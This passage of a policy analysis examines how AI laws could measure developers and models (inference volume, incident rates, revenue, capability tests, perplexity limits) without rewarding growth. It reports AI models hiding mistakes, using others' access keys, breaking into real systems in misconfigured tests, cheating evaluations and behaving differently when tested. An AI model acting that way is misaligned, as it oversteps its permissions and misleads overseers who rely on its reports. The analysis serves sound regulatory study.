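As in Anterola and colleagues' formula, expected harm is n × p × h, where h is the average harm from a failure. To keep it at or below a limit L, a regulator needs

p ≤ L / (n × h)

The permitted failure rate must therefore fall in proportion as volume rises. Suppose the limit is ten serious failures a month:

| Queries a month | Highest permitted failure rate | Failure-free tests needed to show it |
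|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 10 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

A fixed rate would instead subsidize additional queries, as it subsidizes output in emissions policy. The incident rate may also have to fall faster than it has recently. Trout and colleagues' incident rate fell by 80 per cent from 2023 to 2025, but it would have had to fall by about 95 per cent to keep the number of incidents constant.

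If extra inference per task makes a model more capable, its failures may also do more harm. When the number of queries doubles and each failure does three times as much harm, the permitted failure rate per query has to fall to a sixth to keep total expected harm the same.

A regulator can't rely on testing before release to enforce such a limit, as the last column of the table shows. Few developers could run 3 billion realistic tests of every version of a model. The regulator would also have to monitor failures in actual use, with forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues as an early warning.

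### Queries, tokens, operations and energy

Inference volume has four obvious units, and a company can change the total in each without changing how much useful or dangerous work its model does.

| Unit | Can rise without more useful work if | Can fall without less useful work if |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Software splits one job into many requests | One request starts a long job |
| Tokens | Answers become longer | The count omits hidden reasoning or stored text |
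| Operations | A larger model gives the same answer | The provider stores and reuses earlier calculations |
| Energy | Chips are old or partly idle | Chips are newer or handle more requests together |

A query can be a one-line question or the start of a long piece of work. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic described in September 2026, each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Counting such a run as one query would greatly understate the opportunities for failure. For AI agents, which take actions such as running commands and sending data, the number of actions is probably a better measure.

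Tokens reflect the length of a job better, but a wordier model uses more of them for the same job. Suppose a rule allowed ten incidents per trillion tokens. If a developer's model began giving answers twice as long, the developer would be allowed twice as many incidents for the same number of questions. If obligations instead applied above a threshold number of tokens, the developer would prefer a low count.

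The number of operations depends on the model's size and on caching, in which a provider stores the results of processing a text for reuse. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters reads a 9,000-token document and writes a 1,000-token answer. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes about 2 × 10^15 operations. If the provider has already cached the document, it takes about a tenth as many, 2 × 10^14, although the answer and its risks are the same.

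Batching, or handling many requests at once, mainly reduces the energy used per request. The chip can load the model's parameters from memory once for the whole group, but it performs about the same number of operations for each request. Energy is the right measure of AI's environmental impact, but installing more efficient chips doesn't reduce the number of chances for a model to fail.

Energy labels could also reward larger models. Suppose a label rated each model's efficiency with stars, comparing it only with others in its size class, and one class ended at 70 billion parameters. A model with 65 billion parameters that used 2 watt-hours on a set of tasks might rank near the bottom of its class. If its developer enlarged it to 75 billion parameters, raising its energy use to 2.3 watt-hours, it might rank near the top of the next class, among much larger models. It would gain stars while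 using 15 per cent more energy, much as Japanese cars gained easier targets by crossing a weight step. A label that compared all models on energy per task would avoid this. Size classes are still useful to a buyer who has already decided how large a model to run.

A regulator would do best to judge capability by tokens or operations per task, and the number of chances to fail by a count of tasks or actions, with separate totals for uses that differ greatly in risk. A single total that includes a billion spelling corrections is a poorer guide to how often a company's model handles requests related to weapons.

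### What regulators could measure now

The compute thresholds that Ansari surveyed in September 2026 attach no duties to inference. Neither do those in the newer laws of California, New York, Illinois and South Korea, which the survey leaves out.

Technology is not the main obstacle. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference, using the published documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen already have a commercial technology behind them. These ratings bear most directly on measuring volume:

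| Measurement or check | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Tokens used by each request | Deployable now |
| Hidden reasoning and cached text, counted separately | Deployable now |
| Region that handled the request | Deployable now |
| Parts of a mixture-of-experts model that a request used | Near-term, about 2 to 3 years |
| Confirmation from secure hardware of which model ran | Near-term, about 2 to 3 years |
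| Mathematical proof that a stated computation produced the answer | Needs research, about 5 to 10 years |
| Energy used by each request | Speculative |

Token counts are the most developed measure of inference volume because companies bill customers by the token. Billing also gives customers a reason to notice an inflated count, but this check doesn't exist when a company uses its own models.

A rating of "deployable" means that the technology is on sale, but a regulator may still be unable to trust the figures. Ansari finds that the ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates, and that none of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are also one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and rated the other two more cautiously.

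The rating for energy seems harsh, since Ansari acknowledges that data centres have power meters and that chips can report their power use. Providers just don't divide the total among requests. Ansari expects EU reporting rules for data centres to require such figures fairly soon.

A count based on customers' bills misses two kinds of use. One is a developer's internal use, including tests, training and its own employees' work. The developer holds those records, so a law could require it to include them. The other is the use of open-weight models on people's own computers, which no provider records. Ord gives a reason to think the second gap may be limited for the most demanding work. If a model is dangerous only when it uses a great deal of inference, people who run it themselves have to pay for that inference.

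### Incidents and volume in company disclosures

AI companies disclosed many incidents in 2026, but often without the figures needed to judge how common they were. In September OpenAI described six cases of unwanted behaviour, including models that hid mistakes and one that used other people's access keys without permission. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company warned that the reports did not show how often such behaviour occurs. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI also called them an initial set, not a full account. A reader can't tell from six cases whether OpenAI's models are more dangerous than a rival's, used more often or watched more closely.

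Independent lists of incidents have a similar limitation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found more than 100 cases of models cheating in its evaluations but included only the most interesting ones in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The list is useful for learning what can go wrong, but dividing the number of incidents on it by any measure of use would give a meaningless rate.

Anthropic has published denominators for its incident counts, and the incident rate depends heavily on which one is used. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems in six of 141,006 test runs. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but someone had misconfigured them. By September, Anthropic had found one more such run and searched about 481 million transcripts,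 including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated first pass had picked out 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access.

| Denominator | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity runs in the July review | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 7 of 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the September search | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

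The rate falls almost 3,000-fold from the first row to the last, although the number of harmful runs rises. Most of the added transcripts involved no instruction to attack anything, so they offered little opportunity for this kind of harm. The July figure comes closest of the three to measuring exposure. Its rate is probably still too low for the relevant runs, those in which Claude had both orders to break into a system and an open internet connection, because many of the 141,006 runs may not have had such a connection.

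The number of incidents found also depends on how hard a company looks. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident. In October, after extending its review to tasks that used the internet deliberately, it reported less serious cases, such as forms sent to government websites (@IT, *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI disclosed two incidents it rated as critical but had taken months to discover or disclose. A rate calculated soon after a period ends will miss incidents that come to light later, and a company that searches thoroughly may look worse than one that doesn't.

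A low rate can be just as misleading without a total. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found certain unwanted behaviours in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored. At that rate, there could be almost 100 cases in a million completions, or almost 100,000 in a billion.

Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of work sessions by its internal coding agents, which produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity, according to IT Brief UK. Many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the count overstates the rate in normal work. The absence of severe alerts is reassuring but limited evidence. If the total was 30 million sessions, zero severe alerts would still be consistent with a true rate of 1 in 10 million, or 100 severe cases in a billion sessions, even if the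 monitor had missed nothing.

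## Company size and tested capability as alternatives

Training compute, reach and inference volume describe a model or its use. A law can instead measure the company that builds the model, by its spending, revenue or staff, or test what the model can do.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues for measuring companies. Its first argument is that compute is a weak guide to a model's ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, yet it beat many leading models at coding and mathematics because it reasoned at length before answering.

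A disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 strengthened this point. Most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Those models are below the American thresholds, although their developer is one of the leading companies. The disclosure also suggests that Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 was too high.

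Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's security systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. A capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens might work with a weaker model that knows about them. Duties that apply only to models above a certain size would not address any of these dangers.

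One argument for regulating AI companies, rather than only their products, is that they resemble banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if it is badly run. They can approve a drug as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. An AI service is more like a bank's products, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring and its developer keeps changing it.

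Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. The trigger could instead count only spending on computing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the duties open, partly because they may disagree about them. The lightest option is for companies to regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found, including in models they use only internally. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent safety audits before risky decisions. The strictest option would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspections. An advantage of regular reporting is that nobody has to decide when a modified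 model counts as a new one, a problem the EU tries to solve with its one-third rule.

### Small firms, affiliates and open weights

A company that spends $50 million on a model capable of helping someone make a pathogen would be exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that this could become a serious gap if dangerous capabilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer. They suggest a separate set of rules if there are only a few such companies, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if there are many. They still think the largest developers would need special supervision, because new dangers are likely to appear among them first.

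Companies might also divide their spending. A group that spends $1.8 billion a year could do so through three subsidiaries that spend $600 million each, so that none reaches $1 billion alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. This is convincing for subsidiaries, but less convincing for a laboratory that depends on a large investor's money and chips when the investor doesn't legally control it.

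Spending also has weaknesses as a measure. The sample definition covers work intended to develop or train advanced models, so a company spending close to $1 billion could relabel some of that work as safety research. A company that cut its spending would also eventually leave the regime, even if it still held its most dangerous models. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying the duties for as long as the company keeps or offers those models.

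Open-weight releases are harder to handle, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't discuss them. A law on companies can govern the decision to release a model's weights, for example by requiring tests beforehand. After release, however, the developer's monitoring and security no longer apply to the copies. A firm with a dozen employees could remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars and remain far below any spending threshold.

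### California's revenue test

California's SB 53 sets obligations by both training compute and company revenue. A developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish information about each new model of that size and report serious incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Only these large developers face civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

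New York's original RAISE Act instead imposed duties on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train the models it covered, whatever their revenue. The table applies the tests to four hypothetical companies, assuming that none of their models is distilled and that 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million.

| Company | Largest training run | California, and New York as amended | New York's original bill | $1 billion spending trigger |
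|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no sales, spending $2 billion a year | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Basic duties | All duties | Covered |
| Large company with efficient methods, spending $4 billion | 6 × 10^25 | None | None | Covered |
| Large company with very large models, spending $4 billion | 10^27 | All duties | All duties | Covered |
| Small company with a dangerous specialized model, spending $50 million | 10^24 | None | None | Not covered |

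By adopting California's language, New York dropped its full duties for the laboratory in the first row and its coverage of distilled models. A laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing can build models as capable as anyone's. New York also dropped a ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was a greater loss because the ban limited what developers could do, while most of the remaining provisions require them to plan and report.

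The revenue test spares universities and start-ups the cost of the heavier duties. It is also easy to check, since accountants already audit the revenue of most large companies. But it only measures a company's ability to pay, and the second row shows the drawback of also requiring large compute. A company with billions in revenue has no duties under California's law if it trains its models efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold.

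### How companies respond to a cut-off

Like any fixed threshold, a revenue threshold does not reward growth, since a company gets relief only if its revenue falls. Using revenue as a denominator would reward growth. Suppose a rule allowed one serious incident for every $10 million in revenue. A developer with $400 million in revenue and 50 incidents would have to prevent ten of them. If it raised prices by 25 per cent and lost no customers, it would comply without preventing any.

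A threshold can still discourage growth. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. At the time of the research, these included duties to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer than expected above.

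They estimated the cost with a model in which better-managed firms grow larger, using the bunching to infer how much firms will give up to avoid the rules. They calculated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP in their main case, which assumes that French wages are slow to fall, and at 0.9 per cent if wages could adjust freely. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained.

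The loss estimates depend heavily on the assumption about wages, but the clustering is clear in the data. It suggests that some AI companies would hold their revenue just under $500 million if the extra duties were expensive. If the duties cost $5 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as profit, it would give up as much as $25 million of revenue to avoid them. Companies that would otherwise earn between $500 million and $525 million therefore have a reason to stay below the line. A company growing by 5 per cent a year would take a year to pass through that range, but one that doubles its revenue every year would take less than four weeks and would hardly change its plans.

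France's experience is therefore a better guide to slow-growing companies than to leading AI developers. It is also a warning against using staff numbers in AI regulation, because a developer could stay under an employee limit by using contractors, or by giving more work to AI systems, which would reduce human oversight.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability-based trigger avoids several of these problems. If duties begin when a model can carry out a specified kind of cyberattack, growth in the model's size, revenue or number of users neither adds nor removes duties by itself. This holds only if the capability has a fixed definition, which the EU Act's relative test of "high-impact capabilities" does not provide.

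General ability is also an imperfect guide to danger. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) points out that a model may score below the most advanced models on general tests and still help with a cyberattack. Vanschoren proposes that the EU combine general capability tests with safety benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that measure specific harmful behaviour. To limit costs, only models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses would undergo the most demanding tests. This leaves part of the original gap open, because a model with mediocre general ability and one dangerous skill might never undergo those tests.

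Vanschoren considers benchmarks for cybersecurity fairly mature and those for manipulation still at an early stage. A regulator could therefore write a usable threshold for cybersecurity sooner than one for manipulation.

Maldonado would leave these details to the US government's AI testing body. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would go further. According to Portfolio.hu's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), he wants a law letting the authorities stop the training or deployment of a model above certain capability thresholds if it lacks adequate safety guarantees, even without an immediate threat.

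Any such trigger has a serious timing problem. Developers can predict a model's average prediction error from smaller training runs, but they can't reliably predict which skills will appear. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. If a regulator waits for test results, a thief may already have copied the weights.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought new duties. A developer could run weak tests, for example by giving the model little time to reason or no access to tools. Amodei's approach reduces this problem, since a developer without good evidence of safety could not proceed. Regulators could also compare the scores that developers submit with those in their advertising, where they want their models to look as capable as possible.

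A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect the reverse. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking them. That research concerned how models behave rather than what they can do, and a model that deliberately hid a skill would be a harder problem.

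Tests also stop distinguishing between models that can solve most of the tasks. METR estimates the length of the programming tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. If a law had set a threshold at 24 hours, METR could not have told whether the model exceeded it. Harder tasks would help, but a regulator would have to keep producing them as models improve.

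### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that doesn't run out of hard questions. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its log-perplexity over n tokens is

L = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ

A lower score means better predictions. Researchers also call the score pretraining loss because they measure it after the main training run and before reinforcement learning.

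Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 to choosing among 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

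Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, supported the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. However, if "human abilities" included what people can do with AI's help, each better model would raise the limit for the next one.

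Perplexity reflects progress that a compute threshold misses, because a developer that finds a more efficient way to train gets a better score without using more FLOP. But the scores are not yet comparable between companies, because developers use different test texts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports this objection from Microsoft's AI chief, and OpenAI acknowledges it too.

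A model's error per token also depends on how it divides text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, they score 0.80 and 1.00. A regulator could solve this part of the problem by measuring error per character on a shared secret text.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and shares Anthropic's own curve, but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

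The main one is that loss misses what happens after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

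A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three Claude Sonnet models also had almost identical losses, though their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140. The blogger thezvi notices the same pattern over a longer period in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, with little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

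Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. If the limit were 0.70 and a model scored 0.69, its developer could mix 5 per cent random guessing into the model's predictions during the test, which would raise the score to about 0.74, and then switch the guessing off. An inspector who could run the model directly would probably notice, but one who relied on the company's figures would not.

The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to use smaller base models and more reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports Kaplan's warning that flawed rewards in this later training can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fell as its pretrained models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is some evidence that the shift could make models less safe, though Kaplan notes that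 the models' awareness of being tested complicates the results. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes Anthropic's further concern that companies could use their time below the limit to find better ways to train.

A perplexity limit would not reward growth, because further pretraining only brings a model closer to the limit. But companies can grow in ways it doesn't measure, as they can under a compute threshold that leaves out inference. Kaplan's evidence rules out perplexity as the only limit. It is a weaker objection to Pachocki's proposal to use perplexity alongside other measurements, and Pachocki had already acknowledged that the score misses gains from reasoning.

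According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. An index of finished models would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, but it would be available later than a loss figure and would need a steady supply of harder tests. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check the numbers. Constantin points out that OpenAI's post doesn't name a first limit or anyone to enforce it.

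## Combining measures so that growth earns no relief

Each measure of size misses some developers that another would catch, so a law may need several. How the law combines them affects whether a developer can reduce its obligations by growing or splitting up. Suppose three developers differ in how they are large. Fir has trained a very large model and sells it to a few specialists. Hazel offers the public a modest model that 200 million people use. Juniper runs a mid-sized model continuously for its own research and has no outside customers.

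| Developer | Training compute | Monthly users | Tasks a month | Serious incidents a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 200,000 | 20 million | 6 |
| Hazel | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 200 million | 4 billion | 200 |
| Juniper | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,000 | 2 billion | 60 |

### Any one measure or all of them

A law with several size thresholds can cover developers that exceed any of them (an any-of trigger) or only those that exceed all of them (an all-of trigger). It can also average the measures into a score. If the thresholds are 10^26 FLOP, 50 million users and 1 billion tasks a month, dividing a developer's figures by them gives three ratios. The any-of trigger applies if the largest ratio is above 1, the all-of trigger applies if the smallest is above 1, and the score applies if the average is above 1.

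| Developer | Compute ratio | User ratio | Task ratio | Largest | Smallest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 3 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.004 | 1.01 |
| Hazel | 0.05 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.05 | 2.68 |
| Juniper | 0.4 | Almost 0 | 2 | 2 | Almost 0 | 0.80 |

A rule that applies when a developer meets any one of the thresholds covers all three developers, the score covers two, and a rule that applies only when a developer meets every threshold covers none. California's heaviest duties follow the last approach, since they apply only to developers with both large training compute and large revenue.

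None of the three rewards growth, because raising a ratio can't lower the largest, the smallest or the average. They differ in how easily a developer can avoid the obligations. A developer can avoid an all-of trigger by keeping only the easiest measure below its threshold, but to avoid an any-of trigger it has to keep every measure below. A score lets a developer offset a high figure on one measure with a cut in another, and Fir could bring its score below 1 by using 1 per cent less training compute.

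A trigger that requires all its conditions to be met rewards growth if one of them is a rate. Suppose a law covers developers that exceed 10^26 FLOP and have more than 0.1 incidents per million tasks. Fir has 0.3 incidents per million. If it adds 40 million harmless tasks a month, its rate falls to 0.1 and the law no longer applies.

### One cliff or several steps

A law can impose all its duties at one threshold or add them gradually. Suppose the full set costs a company €6 million a year, and each million users brings in €500,000 in annual profit. If every duty begins at 50 million users, a company that would otherwise have between 50 and 62 million makes more profit by staying just below 50 million. If the law instead adds €1 million of duties at 50 million users and another €1 million at every further 10 million, until the full set applies at 100 million, a company gains by staying below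 a step only if it would otherwise have passed that step by less than about 2 million users. If companies are spread evenly across these sizes, they give up a sixth as much growth in total as they would under the single threshold.

The drawback is that a company with 55 million users has only a sixth of the duties. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by imposing cheap and urgent duties, such as incident reporting, at the first step and expensive audits at later steps.

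Tiered rules avoid rewarding growth only if each higher tier adds duties. *Is efficient sufficient?* (Calwell 2010), a paper for a European energy-efficiency group, describes a 2007 US law that sorted light bulbs into broad ranges of brightness and set one wattage cap for each range. The cheapest way to comply was to sell a bulb at the dim end of its range, and the first new products were at that end. Customers who wanted as much light as before had a reason to buy from the next range up, where the wattage cap was higher.

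### Banks at the end of the year

Bank supervisors already combine several measures of size and connection. Each year they score the world's largest banks on 13 indicators, including derivatives and repurchase agreements (short-term loans backed by securities), and sort them into "buckets" by score, as Naylor (2024) describes. A bank in a higher bucket must hold more capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses). Crossing one bucket threshold raises the requirement by 0.5 to 1 per cent of risk-weighted assets, or €5 billion to €10 billion for a bank with €1 trillion of such assets. The 2025 list had 29 banks. Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up a bucket and Deutsche Bank moved down one, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*.

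This system doesn't reward growth, since a bank that grows on any indicator gets a higher score if its rivals stay the same. But banks report figures only for the end of the business year, so a bank can shrink for a few days and then grow back, a practice known as window dressing.

Pliszka and Schlam (2025), in a paper for Germany's central bank, found that at year-end, banks on the list cut the exposures that count towards their scores by about twice as much as other banks, then reversed the cuts early in the new year. The pattern was strongest among banks near a bucket line or with high surcharges. Economists compared banks' behaviour before and after the scoring began, and attribute about half of the year-end fall in derivatives contracts to the scoring, or €30 trillion, around 5 per cent of global activity. A few European banks seem to have escaped the list in some years.

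*GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, a paper from the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, disputes this. It finds no clear and compelling case for systematic window dressing in US data from 2018 to 2023 and suggests that other economic forces may be at work. The Forum's members have an interest in the answer, but the objection has some merit because banks outside the scoring also shrink at year-end. The best evidence is therefore the comparison between those banks and the listed ones. It implies that the rule causes roughly half of the listed banks' cuts, though US banks may behave differently from the rest.

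A combined score makes window dressing easier because a bank can choose which indicator to cut. Listed banks cut their derivatives and their lending to other financial firms, which they can reverse within days, but not their branches or mortgages. A rule that applied when a bank exceeded any one threshold would limit this, because a bank still over another threshold would gain nothing by cutting its derivatives.

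### Look-back periods

Supervisors can also remove much of the reward by measuring size on more than one day. Suppose a bank holds €100 billion of derivatives for most of the year but only €70 billion in the last week of December.

| Figures used | Reported amount |
|---|---|
| Year-end only | €70 billion |
| Average of quarter-ends | €92.5 billion |
| Average of month-ends | €97.5 billion |
| Daily average | €99.4 billion |

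The Basel Committee, the international body behind the scoring, consulted on all three kinds of average and preferred the daily one, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*.

AI laws also need a look-back period for measures that a developer can quickly reverse. Juniper could pause its model on the day of a count, and Hazel could close its free service for a week. Training compute needs no look-back period, because a developer can't undo a training run.

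Averaging users over a long period delays duties for a fast-growing service. If the threshold is 50 million users, a service that starts from nothing and adds 10 million every month will pass it in the sixth month, but its average over the previous twelve months won't pass it until the eleventh. The law could avoid this delay by starting duties when the latest month's count passes the threshold and ending them only after a full year below it. The Digital Services Act already has a one-year rule like this for leaving its strictest tier.

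Look-back periods work for thresholds but don't remove a rate standard's reward for growth. If permitted harm depends on a company's average output over several years, the company still gets most of the subsidy for producing more, as it does in emissions policy.

### Counting models or companies

Counting users across a company and its affiliates stops a developer from avoiding a threshold by splitting its users among several versions of a model.

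Once a developer's models are above a threshold, duties for each model push it the other way, towards having fewer and larger ones. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost for models of three sizes. Adding up its components gives these totals:

| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
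|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34 per cent |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42 per cent |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07 per cent |

A hundredfold increase in compute raises the compliance cost by only about 70 per cent. Compliance for ten models of 10^24 FLOP would together cost €8.2 million, compared with less than €1 million for a single model trained with the same total compute.

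The estimate assumes that five extra employees on San Francisco salaries spend three months evaluating the smallest model, and that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens their work by a third. Outside evaluators charge between €100,000 and €410,000, a range that allows for a model failing its first evaluation. Documentation and a quality management system add €360,000 whatever the model's size.

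The percentages are less reliable than the amounts in euros. The Future Society counts chip purchases and a year of salaries as investment, which makes the cost of compliance look small by comparison. The European Commission puts the cost of training a model at the 10^25 threshold at tens of millions of euros. If training costs €30 million, compliance costs about 3 per cent of that. The Future Society was also campaigning for stricter rules, and it based its estimate on the European Parliament's draft, which differs from the final Act. It left out the cost of protecting a model against theft, which could be substantial.

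The estimate is also wrong in the other direction, because it includes a separate quality management system for every model, at about €330,000 each, when a company could share one across all its models. With a shared system, ten small models would cost about €5.3 million, still more than five times as much as one large model.

The usual reply is that small developers are mostly exempt. In 2023 The Future Society found only two companies with models above 10^25 FLOP and six with models between 10^24 and 10^25. *The AI Act* (2022), a study of small and medium-sized firms by the consultancy Intellera, used an example company with 150 employees and an annual AI research budget of €3.4 million. Compliance for the smallest model in the table would take about a quarter of that budget, but such a company couldn't afford the €61 million needed to build the model.

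This addresses the concern about small companies but not the one about small models. A large developer with ten specialized models above a threshold can save money by merging them into one. Regulators would then have fewer models to test, but the merged model might combine skills that were safer apart, such as knowledge of pathogens and the ability to order supplies online. The law can weaken this incentive by imposing quality management and security duties once per company, and by basing the amount of testing on what the models can do and how people use them.

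### Standards that tighten as products grow

Regulators have had to deal with growth in the size of appliances for decades. Calwell observed in 2010 that most governments let a product's permitted energy use rise in a straight line with its size, such as the volume of a refrigerator or the area of a screen. Under Australia's first television standard, doubling a screen from 500 to 1,000 square inches nearly doubled the power it could use. An 82-inch television that used about 400 kilowatt-hours a year, as much as an efficient refrigerator, could carry the US government's Energy Star efficiency label. Arizona homes with the label used 12 per cent more electricity on average than homes without it, mainly because labelled homes tend to be larger, according to Calwell.

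None of this proves that the rules made people buy bigger products. Large screens were getting cheaper, and Calwell has no evidence comparable to the bunching of Japanese cars. Refrigerators also show that total energy use can fall under a rule that lets larger products use more. Their average volume in America grew by 17 per cent, but efficiency improved much faster, so a new refrigerator's annual energy use fell from more than 1,600 kilowatt-hours in the early 1970s to less than 500 by 2010.

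Calwell recommended a progressive standard, under which the allowance rises more slowly as a product grows and eventually stops rising. Energy Star had just proposed one for televisions. An earlier European purchasing programme, Energy+, combined a rate with an absolute limit. From 2000 to 2004, a qualifying refrigerator had to use less energy for its volume than the best official class allowed, and no more than 280 kilowatt-hours a year whatever its size.

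The EU adopted a curve that flattens in a 2019 regulation of the European Commission (2019). Since March 2023 the limit for a standard 4K television, rearranged to give the permitted power P in watts, has been

P = 0.9 × [270 × tanh(0.02 + 0.004 × (A − 11)) + 15] − 1

A is the screen area in square decimetres, and the function tanh rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off at 1. The formula leaves out an allowance for automatic brightness control.

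| Screen size | Area (square decimetres) | Permitted power | Extra power for one more square decimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 inches | 50 | 55 W | 0.94 W |
| 60 inches | 100 | 100 W | 0.85 W |
| 85 inches | 200 | 171 W | 0.56 W |
| 120 inches | 400 | 236 W | 0.15 W |

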